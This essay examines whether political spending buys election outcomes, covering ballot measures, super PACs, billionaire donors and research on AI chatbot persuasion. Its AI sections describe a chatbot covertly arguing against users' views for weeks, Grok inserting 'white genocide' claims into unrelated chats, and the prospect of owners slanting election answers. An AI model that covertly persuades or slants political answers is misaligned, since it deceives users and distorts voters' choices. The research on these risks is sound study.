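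Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, sees the defeat as part of California voters' long habit of rejecting higher taxes. But a general dislike of taxes is not enough to explain it, because the same voters approved a tax on high incomes, according to *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026). Voters may have objected to taxing assets rather than income, listened to Newsom, or responded to the advertising.

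The money could have decided the result even if it was spent very inefficiently. If 11 million people voted, about as many as in California's 2022 midterm, the opponents won by about 620,000 votes. Their campaign then decided the result if it won over at least 310,000 people who would otherwise have voted the other way. At that minimum, it would have spent about $1,200 per person, six times the estimated price of a vote in a Senate race.

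### Spending for and against ballot measures

Older research, such as political scientist Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999), found that money was much better at defeating ballot measures than at passing them. This makes sense because voters who are unsure about a complicated proposal can vote no to keep things as they are, and opponents need to find only one part of it that worries them.

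But the selection problem could create the same pattern if supporters spend most when a measure is in trouble. In 2006 Thomas Stratmann tried to avoid this problem by comparing votes on the same California measures in different television markets. He found that advertising on both sides moved votes, and that supporters' advertising was at least as effective as opponents'. Proposition 42, which won with the help of heavy spending, fits Stratmann's finding better than Gerber's.

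Opponents' spending may have defeated Proposal 3, a 2012 Michigan ballot measure that would have required utilities to generate at least 25 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Bombardini and Trebbi report that most voters supported it two months before the election. After an opposition campaign that two utilities largely paid for, voters rejected it by 62 to 38 percent. Part of this account comes from the communications firm that ran the campaign, which has an interest in taking credit. Some of the early support would probably have disappeared anyway as voters learned the details.

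Voters deciding a ballot measure have no candidate to dislike. Steyer's opponents could turn his campaign for governor into a judgement on him, but the billionaires who fought Proposition 40 were not running for office.

### Crypto money in Ohio and in Congress

Fairshake is a super PAC that represents the cryptocurrency industry. Its main donors in 2024 were the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which later also funded Leading the Future. With two allied super PACs, Fairshake spent more than $130 million on that year's congressional elections. It wanted friendlier rules for digital currencies, but its advertisements were mostly about other things.

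Fairshake spent its largest sum, about $40 million, on defeating Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate committee that oversees banking and was sceptical of crypto. He lost to the Republican Bernie Moreno by about 206,000 votes, or 3.6 points. Switching half that many votes at $200 each would have cost about $21 million, so Fairshake's money might have been enough to decide the race. But the two sides together spent several hundred million dollars, and at that level of spending each extra vote must have cost far more than $200. Donald Trump also carried Ohio by 11 points, and Brown lost despite doing much better than his party's presidential candidate.

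Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026 and won. By White's count of crypto and AI spending, described in the previous section, the industry spent more than $64 million on the losing side. That was about 60 percent more than it spent against Brown in 2024, when he lost. The national swing towards the Democrats explains the change better than anything the industry did.

Crypto companies got much of what they wanted in July 2025, when Congress passed the GENIUS Act. It created federal rules for stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for it, although the industry had just helped to defeat one of their colleagues. They may have feared that Fairshake would target them too, in which case its earlier spending influenced their votes without it having to spend more. But Republicans now controlled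 the White House and both chambers, Trump had promised to help the industry, and some of those Democrats had other reasons to want rules for stablecoins.

Fairshake also faced almost no organised opposition. No group with comparable money urged voters in 2024 to reject candidates for supporting crypto. Most super PAC spending is less one-sided. Bombardini and Trebbi cite research finding that super PACs on the left and right largely cancel each other out.

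### Musk in 2024

Elon Musk spent about $288 million on the 2024 elections, mainly to help elect Trump. Bombardini and Trebbi find that this was about a quarter of 1 percent of the revenue of his two largest companies, Tesla and SpaceX. His super PAC ran much of Trump's door-to-door campaign. The FEC had ruled earlier that year that super PACs could coordinate canvassing with candidates, though they may not coordinate television advertisements with them.

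After the election, Trump put Musk in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency, an effort to cut federal staff and spending. In early 2025 Musk's team gained access to systems across the government and helped dismantle whole agencies. Few donors have received so much power over the government, and Musk's companies were doing business with some of the agencies involved.

State results give little sign that Musk's money decided the 2024 presidential election, though Bombardini and Trebbi write that many people consider it decisive. It could have been, because Trump would have lost if Kamala Harris had won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, where his margins added up to about 230,000 votes. But those three states moved between 1.5 and about 4 points towards Trump between 2020 and 2024, while the country as a whole moved about 6. If Musk's canvassing had made the difference, one would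 expect larger shifts in the states where he concentrated it. Democrats also campaigned hard there, which may hide an effect, and Harris's campaign outspent Trump's.

To get his government role, Musk only needed Trump to value his help, whether or not it had decided the election. The role was therefore a form of access, which the president could end at any time. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025. In June he campaigned against Trump's main tax and spending bill, saying it would add too much to the deficit, but Congress passed it a month later.

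### Conditions that favour the spender

Spenders succeeded more easily when few voters were paying attention to their real aim. The tax holiday was a provision in a large tax law, and Fairshake did not tell viewers of its Ohio advertisements that the race was about crypto. Bombardini and Trebbi describe an extreme case in New Orleans, where the energy company Entergy wanted to build a power plant. Consultants working for Entergy spent $55,000 on actors who posed as supporters at two city council meetings. The council approved the plant. When the public found out about the actors, the council fined Entergy $5 million, about 90 times what they had cost.

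Low public attention can't be essential to success, because Proposition 40 was one of the most prominent contests of 2026. The billionaires in that contest had the advantage of defending existing law. Most attempts to change the law fail no matter how much anyone spends, as 92 percent of the energy policies in Kang's study did.

The Waxman–Markey climate bill, which passed the House in 2009 but never got a Senate vote, suggests that money spent on blocking a bill also achieves more than money spent on passing one. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used share prices to estimate which companies would gain or lose from the bill, then compared those estimates with each company's lobbying spending. The companies that expected to gain spent more, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy institute. But the expected losers lobbied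 more effectively. Meng and Rode calculate that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 percent. EPIC's published abstract puts the expected cost to society at $60 billion.

That effect is far larger than the 0.05 points in Kang's study, which averages over hundreds of mostly obscure proposals. The larger estimate also comes from a model, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the bill without lobbying. Lobbyists who oppose change can easily claim too much credit, since many of the bills they fight would have died anyway.

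A divided or absent opposition helped the spenders in nearly every case. California's Democrats disagreed about the billionaire tax, and its supporters had less than a tenth of the opponents' money. Fairshake's favoured candidates faced no heavy opposition spending over crypto. Musk had no such advantage when he spent money on the 2026 Texas Senate race.

The advantage of backing someone who is already strong is harder to interpret. Moreno was a Republican in a state that Trump won easily, and the universities that profited from lobbying had a senator on the right committee before they spent anything. Money given to a likely winner probably buys attention afterwards rather than the election. Musk's position in 2025 depended on Trump's victory, and Fairshake spent $64 million in Ohio in 2026 but ended up with a senator who had even less reason to like the industry than before.

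## Does AI make votes cheaper to win?

Canvassers can answer voters' questions, but they reach far fewer people than television advertisements, which reach millions. A chatbot can hold a separate conversation with every willing voter for about five cents each in computing, according to *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). Whether that makes votes cheaper to win depends on how often a conversation changes a voter's mind and how much it costs to get voters to have one.

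### What one conversation does

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 percent. Both differences were 3 to 4 points on the scale. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

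A rich campaign would gain little from using a bigger model or knowing more about each voter. Training with ten times as much computing power made the model about 1.6 points more persuasive, and tailoring the argument to the person added about 0.4. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence helped more, making the conversation 27 percent more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade did.

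Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would be most persuasive. Using it to choose replies raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. A group with modest means could therefore have a chatbot nearly as persuasive as a billionaire's. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

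Not every experiment finds that conversation helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial American issues.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

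| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Debaters who came back for about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

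The AI seems to be more persuasive than people because it fits in more arguments, so its lead might be smaller on a doorstep, where canvassers can talk instead of type. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

Most of the effect had also worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A campaign that used AI in spring would lose most of the benefit by November, as campaigns that use canvassers and television do.

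### Candidates, ballot measures and petitions

Changing someone's choice of president is harder than changing their opinion on a policy. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved people 2 to 3 points towards the chatbot's candidate on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the shift remained a month later. David Rand, one of Lin's colleagues, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

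The effects were larger elsewhere. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits, which is consistent with human campaigns, where voters who know less are easier to persuade. But familiarity can't fully explain the differences, because the chatbots in Canada and Poland argued for leading national politicians, and The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points among opposing voters there, about one in ten of whom changed their stated vote. Participants in all these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

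AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, whereas changes of opinion came mostly from people who didn't. The fact-heavy approach changed the most opinions but produced the fewest signatures.

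A campaign might therefore do better using AI to get its supporters to vote than to convert its opponents, as human canvassers did in North Carolina. But signing a petition takes a minute and people did it straight after the conversation, while voting takes longer and may be weeks away. In the experiments with canvassers, an AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. When people were given another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

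### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these experiments assigned people to a conversation meant to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a platform much like ChatGPT or Claude and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the platform, 3,160 people entered the experiment.

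The researchers divided participants at random into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, but at the end, each person in one of these groups had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it connects easily to jobs, money and AI.

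Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign gained 1 percentage point (with a plausible range from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7), compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

Much of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the treated group's conversations, although the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the platform for all three groups. By the end, 40 percent of the treated group had still never seen basic income mentioned.

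The argument's rarity doesn't fully explain why the effect was so small. Treatment raised the chance that a person would encounter the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If encountering it had been as persuasive as an open conversation, which moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, the whole group would have moved by about half that, or 0.18, five times the actual shift. People who encountered it moved by only about 0.068 standard deviations. Those whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings encountered the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

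The hidden arguments were probably too short. A typical hidden conversation contained about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, still well below 0.36.

Even though this campaign was restrained, people in the treated group were somewhat more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they used it about as much during the study. A company that argued more forcefully would probably change more minds and also lose more users.

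A determined company could do more than Velez and colleagues, who changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training, and filtered out mentions that seemed forced. Their participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material. But most companies trying to influence an election would face a harder subject than basic income, because people have firmer opinions about parties and presidents.

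### The price of a conversation

The total effect on an electorate is the effect of one conversation multiplied by the share of voters who have one. If an open conversation moves support for a little-known policy by 21 points and 5 percent of voters have one, support in the whole electorate moves by

0.21 × 0.05 = 0.0105

or about 1 point, before the other side replies. The table repeats this for other shares of voters. Its last column uses 2.5 points for a presidential candidate, the middle of the American range in Lin and colleagues' experiment, and treats a point on their preference scale as a point of the vote.

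| Share of voters who have the conversation | Gain for a little-known policy | Gain for a presidential candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.21 points | 0.03 points |
| 5 percent | 1.05 points | 0.13 points |
| 25 percent | 5.25 points | 0.63 points |
| 50 percent | 10.5 points | 1.25 points |

To test what it costs to start such conversations, Chen and colleagues spent about $200 on Facebook-style advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot. Fifty-five people did, at $3.68 each including computing. Offering $1 for taking part lowered the cost to $2.64. On Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys, it would be about $2.39. In their survey experiment on college fees for illegal immigrants, support was still about 5 points higher five weeks after a conversation. At that rate, changing one person's mind costs between $48 and $74, compared with their estimate of $100 for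 video advertisements.

That comparison favours AI. In the same survey experiments, chatbots and videos were about equally persuasive when people had to pay attention. To estimate real-life costs, the researchers assumed that an advertisement works only 1 percent as well in real life as in the survey, but that a chatbot works equally well in both. The median expert they consulted put the figure for advertisements at 14 percent, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per changed mind. Evidence from real elections suggests that advertising is much less effective than that, costing about $200 per vote in a Senate race. Researchers have not yet tested chatbots against election results in a similar way.

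Newer models may persuade better than the ones Chen and colleagues used. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared several companies' models directly with campaign advertisements and concluded that AI can be "a powerful alternative for persuasion". But even a more persuasive model can't persuade voters who never talk to it.

If a conversation with an AI costs $3.68 and a third of its effect lasts until election day, the lasting effect on support for a little-known policy would be 7 points, and a vote would cost about $53. For a presidential candidate, the lasting effect would be about 0.8 points and a vote would cost about $440, more than the $365 that Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw estimated for television. AI may therefore make votes cheaper mainly where voters know little, and hardly at all in the best-known contests.

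The low prices also apply only to the few people who respond. Chen and colleagues showed 8,253 people the advertisement offering $1, and 73 of them, less than 1 percent, sent the chatbot at least two messages. They calculate that showing it to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 votes. In the invented Senate race with 2 million voters, the same response rate would produce about 18,000 conversations and 900 votes. The campaign would run out of people willing to talk at that price after spending only about $65,000.

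### What could get more voters talking

A campaign could pay people more. If it offered $20 each in the invented Senate race and half the voters accepted, it would spend $20 million. If the conversations raised support for a well-known candidate by 2.5 points, the campaign would win 25,000 votes at $800 each. If they raised support for a little-known policy by 21 points, it would win 210,000 votes at about $95 each. The real price depends on how many people would accept, which we can't tell from the small tests so far. Many of those who took the money might also be less attentive than the volunteers were.

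Campaigns can also start conversations themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that some reportedly use AI to answer replies. A text costs less than a canvasser's visit, but it leads to a conversation only if the voter is willing to reply.

Some voters now ask AI for advice without any campaign prompting them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to vote strategically in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member.

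Requests for voting recommendations are rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which about 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that political conversations were about as common as those about home furnishing, and that 3 percent of them ended in advice. The share of conversations that were political rose by about 20 percent in states with May primaries.

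More people may ask than these percentages suggest, because one person has many conversations. Someone who has ten a week will have 100 in the ten weeks before an election. At the September rates, 100 such users would together have about 51 conversations about elections and make about one request for a recommendation. But many of those conversations would come from people who follow politics closely, whom Velez and colleagues expect to be the hardest to persuade.

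The owner of a popular AI assistant could reach voters without paying for their attention. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and people noticed quickly. Slanted answers would be harder to notice if the chatbot gave them only to users who brought up an election. Outsiders could still detect the slant by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions, but perhaps not before people voted.

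Control over an assistant could matter even if every campaign could use equally good AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. The experiment on basic income suggests that hidden persuasion has little effect, but even a gain of 1 point could decide some close races. To gain that much across an electorate, the assistant would have to reach nearly all voters and be as persuasive about candidates as it was about basic income.

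### Rivals and public dislike

In these persuasion experiments, each participant heard an AI argue for only one side. In a real election, the opponent can use the same tools, and good ones may not be expensive, since a small model matched GPT-4o. If both sides persuaded equally well and reached the same voters, most of the effect would cancel out, as it does with television advertising. The side that could pay for more conversations would still have an advantage, because voters' attention would be the scarce resource.

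People also dislike being approached by AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue they cared about and imagine being contacted by a campaign on the other side. The study randomly varied whether the contact came from a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or to persuade.

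People found the approach less acceptable when the campaigner was an AI rather than a human, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in the United Kingdom. In both countries, they also viewed the organisation behind it about half a point more negatively. They saw the contact as less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Yet they were just as willing to take part.

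So this dislike may not reduce the number of conversations at first, though it could hurt the campaign's reputation and make people harder to reach later. The study measured reactions to an imagined approach and did not measure whether anyone would change their vote over it. Knowing they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to make people resist its arguments either. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that said it was an AI was as persuasive as one that said it was human.

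Suspected bias is a bigger problem for the persuader. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. A chatbot whose owner has well-known political views could therefore be less persuasive, particularly to the opponents the owner most needs to convince.

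### Would cheap persuasion divide the public?

If large shifts in opinion became affordable, powerful people might not build the biggest majority they could. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs the support of at least half the public to carry out one of two policies. The policy it prefers can change unpredictably from one period to the next. The elite can pay to shift opinion, which then stays where the elite left it. Large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

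Suppose the right policy is worth $100 million to the elite in each period, and the cost of shifting public opinion rises with the square of the shift. If moving opinion by 10 points costs $25 million, moving it by 20 costs $100 million, which is the most the elite would pay for one period's policy. If the elite changes its mind about a policy that 70 percent of the public supports, it has to spend the full $100 million to switch, whereas switching costs nothing if the public is evenly split.

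An even split therefore works as insurance. In the model, a single elite never moves opinion away from 50 percent, and it may spend money to divide a public that already agrees with it. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a quarter, the same $100 million shifts opinion by 40 points, and the elite moves opinion towards an even split faster.

When two elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies, the one in office can also build a majority too large for its rival to overturn. In the example, a majority of 70 percent is enough at the original cost of persuasion, but 90 percent is needed after AI cuts that cost to a quarter. If persuasion becomes cheaper still, the rival can overturn any majority, and in Kunievsky's simulations opinion again moves towards an even split. At higher costs, competition between the elites can keep the public more united.

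These results depend on assumptions that may not fit rich donors. The model lets only the elite in office shift opinion, so it leaves out an opposition that campaigns at the same time. A billionaire who always wants lower taxes has no reason to divide a public that already agrees. Kunievsky also uses "polarised" to mean evenly split, regardless of how much the two sides dislike each other. The strategy works only if opinion stays where the elite leaves it. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, about 85 percent of AI's effect had disappeared within five to ten months, so an elite that relied on AI would have to keep paying for persuasion.

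## Would the limits hold for fortunes many times larger?

Musk put $445 million into the 2026 congressional elections, less than 0.05 percent of a trillion dollars. One percent would be $10 billion, more than candidates raised and outside groups spent on those elections combined. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), which draws on federal filings, reports that candidates in the 474 House and Senate races it covers raised $3.33 billion and outside groups spent $3.69 billion.

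Only Musk has had a fortune that large. He passed a trillion dollars in June 2026, when his rocket company SpaceX sold shares to the public. *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026) puts his wealth at $1.32 trillion on June 16, $683.6 billion at the start of August and $1.04 trillion in early October. By December 3 Bloomberg's index put it at just over $900 billion, according to NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026). The table uses Forbes figures for December 1 from InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). Everyone in the table owes part of their wealth to companies that build AI or supply its chips, servers and data centres.

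| Person | Main companies | Fortune | 1 percent of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, Tesla | $890 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | $377 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Larry Page | Google | $244 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Sergey Brin | Google | $225 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | $218 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Michael Dell | Dell | $194 billion | $1.9 billion |
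| Larry Ellison | Oracle | $150 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | $133 billion | $1.3 billion |

Huang could have matched Musk's $445 million with a third of 1 percent of his fortune.

Most of this wealth is in shares, which the owner has to sell or borrow against before spending. More than a quarter of Musk's SpaceX shares have not vested, so he does not fully own them yet. But he would have little trouble raising $10 billion. On one Monday in October, a rise in SpaceX's share price made him about $63 billion richer.

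### What the contest model predicts

Suppose r is 1 and a rival spends a fixed amount y, whatever the other side does. The contest model then gives the best spend for a prize worth V as

x = √(yV) − y

If the rival spends $10 million and the prize is worth $1 billion, the best amount to spend is $90 million, which gives a 90 percent chance of winning. If the prize is worth $100 billion, the best amount is $990 million, which gives a 99 percent chance. A prize 100 times larger therefore justifies spending only 11 times as much.

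The size of the spender's fortune does not appear in the formula. If the best amount to spend is $90 million, someone worth $50 million can't spend that much, but someone worth $5 billion can, and having a trillion would not change the best amount. But a bigger fortune usually means a bigger stake. A 5 percent wealth tax, like the one Californians rejected, would cost a person worth $20 billion $1 billion and a person worth $2 trillion $100 billion.

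A donor who wants something other than money may also spend more as he gets richer. Suppose he would give up 1 percent of his fortune to be certain of a stricter immigration law. If he has $100 billion, he values the law at $1 billion and spends $90 million. If he has $1 trillion, he values it at $10 billion and spends $306 million, which gives him a 97 percent chance of winning.

The table shows how much these results depend on the assumptions.

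| Assumption | Best spend and chance, $1 billion prize | Best spend and chance, $100 billion prize |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1, rival spends $10 million | $90 million, 90% | $990 million, 99% |
| r = 0.1, rival spends $10 million | $25 million, 52% | $2.3 billion, 63% |
| r = 0.01, rival spends $10 million | $2.5 million, 50% | $250 million, 51% |
| r = 1, rival has a tenth of the stake and responds | $83 million, 91% | $8.3 billion, 91% |
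| r = 1, rival has an equal stake and responds | $250 million, 50% | $25 billion, 50% |

A very rich person may spend a lot on politics even if money has little effect. With r at 0.1 and $100 billion at stake, the best spend is $2.3 billion, and the spender still loses more than a third of the time. Each extra percentage point in the chance of winning is worth $1 billion, so it is worth buying at any price below that. Huge spending by a trillionaire would therefore not show that money works well.

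If the prize is 100 times larger and the rival responds, both sides spend 100 times as much, and each wins as often as before.

### Could opponents keep up?

Ten million dollars is very little for a rival to spend in a major American race. In Texas, Talarico's campaign alone had spent $136.4 million by late October, according to USAFacts' *How much are candidates spending for the 2026 midterm?* (2026). Against a rival whose spending is fixed at that amount, the best amount to spend for a $100 billion prize rises to about $3.6 billion, and the chance of winning falls slightly, to 96 percent.

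In practice, rivals do respond. *In Top Senate Races, Parties Spend to a Tie* (Vandewalker 2026) finds that Democrats matched or nearly matched Republicans in the most expensive Senate contests. By Semblen's count, the 25 largest individual donors to outside groups gave almost five times as much in support of Republicans ($849 million) as in support of Democrats ($173 million). Yet total outside spending was $1.91 billion for Republicans and $1.71 billion for Democrats, so Democrats made up most of the difference from other sources.

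Ordinary donors probably couldn't match $10 billion. In 2000, 21 million people gave an average of about $115. Reaching $10 billion would take 87 million people giving that amount, before adjusting for inflation.

Other billionaires could match $10 billion of political spending by Musk. *There are now a record 3,300 billionaires in the world* (Hong, 2026) puts billionaires' combined wealth at $19.7 trillion, of which Musk has less than 5 percent. If the people who hold half of the remaining wealth opposed him, they could match his spending by giving about 0.1 percent of what they have. They might do so over immigration or abortion, but they would be on the same side about a tax that all of them would have to pay.

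### Saturation and free-riding

A donor with a larger fortune does not have more voters to persuade. In the hypothetical Senate race from the section on votes, only 20,000 people were open to persuasion, and a donor with $10 billion could win no more of them than a donor with $50 million. Television stations also have limited airtime, so a donor spending billions on ads would drive up their price.

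The money can pay for campaigns in more places. Spread evenly over the 474 House and Senate races, $10 billion is about $21 million per race, compared with the roughly $15 million that all sides put into the average race in 2026. It could also go to primaries and to offices such as state treasurer, where Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw found that each advertisement wins more votes. Saturation therefore limits what a trillionaire can do in one famous race much more than what he can do across the country.

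Companies free-ride less as ownership becomes more concentrated. Suppose a favour is worth $1 billion to an industry, opponents spend $10 million and r is 1. A company that would get 1 percent of the benefit does best to spend nothing. One that would get 5 percent does best to spend $12 million. One that would get 60 percent does best to spend $67 million, which gives it an 87 percent chance of winning. So if a few companies come to dominate AI, each will have more reason to pay for favourable policy itself.

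The $102 million Brin spent against California's billionaire tax was probably worth it regardless of what other donors did. Fortune reported that he could have owed $13 billion, so the spending was worth it if it cut the tax's chance of passing by at least 0.8 percentage points. For an ordinary voter with a few thousand dollars at stake, a $100 gift would have had to change the odds by several points to be worth it.

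### Distrust and threats

Courts won't enforce a bargain with a senator, whether the buyer is a sugar company or a trillionaire. Having more at stake may even weaken the trillionaire's position, because officials can ask for more once they see what a favour is worth to him, as in Gregor's model. Officials also have leverage over an owner whose fortune is tied up in a few companies. Musk's SpaceX, for example, needs government contracts and permission to launch. His $288 million in political spending in 2024 got him a role in government, but it did not stop Congress from passing a tax and spending bill he opposed.

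Extra money could matter most for making threats. The sugar industry's PACs could have carried out their full threat in only seven House races. A donor with $10 billion could spend $10 million against each of the 435 House members and have more than half the money left, so legislators would no longer be protected by being too numerous to punish.

Such fear already seems to affect candidates. In September 2026, Politico reported that consultants were warning Democrats not to talk about regulating AI. Waldman (2026) thinks regulation would be very popular, but writes in *$1 billion in Secret Cash Is Reshaping the Midterms* that the consultants expected tech companies to spend millions in the races of outspoken candidates. The report doesn't show how many candidates took the advice. Annie Andrews attacked data centres in South Carolina and won, which may make future threats less frightening.

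### The law and backlash

American law limits the kinds of political spending that are least useful to a rich person. It caps gifts to a candidate at $7,000, whatever the donor's wealth, but does not limit independent spending. Texas Tribune (2026) noted that Paxton had less reason to worry about his weak fundraising after the Supreme Court removed the limits on party spending coordinated with candidates. That ruling helps a party with thousands of rich donors more than one with a single trillionaire, because an individual's gifts to a party committee are still limited.

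A cap on total spending holds up better. A British party that may spend £34 million before an election can't exceed that limit however rich its backer is, although the backer can pay for the party's work between elections. Fines become a weaker deterrent as fortunes grow, but prison sentences don't. The $5 million that New Orleans fined Entergy for using paid actors would be 0.0005 percent of a trillion-dollar fortune.

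Backlash should get stronger, because very large sums attract news coverage. If every voter knows about the donor, and that knowledge loses a Senate candidate more than 1 point, then advertising that wins the candidate 1 point does more harm than good. But the evidence from Wisconsin and Texas doesn't show whether the loss would be that large.

A donor could try to avoid this by hiding the source of the money. Waldman cites a New York Times count of $1 billion of dark money in the 2026 elections by late summer. A donor hiding $10 billion would have to move ten times as much as that count found, without anyone tracing the money to one of the few people who have that much.

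### Spending outside campaigns

A very large fortune can buy a major newspaper or social network, which ordinary political donors can't afford. Bezos paid $250 million for the *Washington Post* in 2013, and Musk and his backers paid $44 billion for Twitter, now X, in 2022. The Twitter purchase cost about 100 times what Musk spent on the 2026 elections, but unlike an advertising campaign, it left him with a business he can sell. American election law generally doesn't count a news outlet's own reporting and commentary as campaign spending.

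Media can shift votes. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns whose cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with similar towns that didn't have it yet. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. That is as much as a presidential candidate gains from the heaviest plausible advertising advantage, and Fox's viewers chose to watch. But viewers can leave, and the owner of a social network doesn't fully control what its users write. According to Mesa, X users attached corrections to posts about Talarico from Musk's own super PAC in 2026, after the super PAC cut off a debate clip mid-sentence.

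Paying people directly would be harder. Burleigh calculated that in October Musk could have given everyone on Earth $89.40 and remained the world's richest person. But federal law makes it a crime to pay someone to vote, and with a secret ballot the buyer can't check how that person voted. Suppose a donor legally gave 130 million Americans $77 each, with no conditions, at a total cost of $10 billion. If one recipient in 20 changed their vote out of gratitude, each changed vote would cost about $1,500, more than seven times the estimated price of a vote in a Senate race.

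He could instead promise a region a factory or a hospital. A company can choose where to build, and a legislator whose district gains 5,000 jobs has a reason to listen to the company, as Bombardini and Trebbi found with large employers. But the company can't openly trade the factory for a vote in Congress, and it can't easily take the factory away once it's built.

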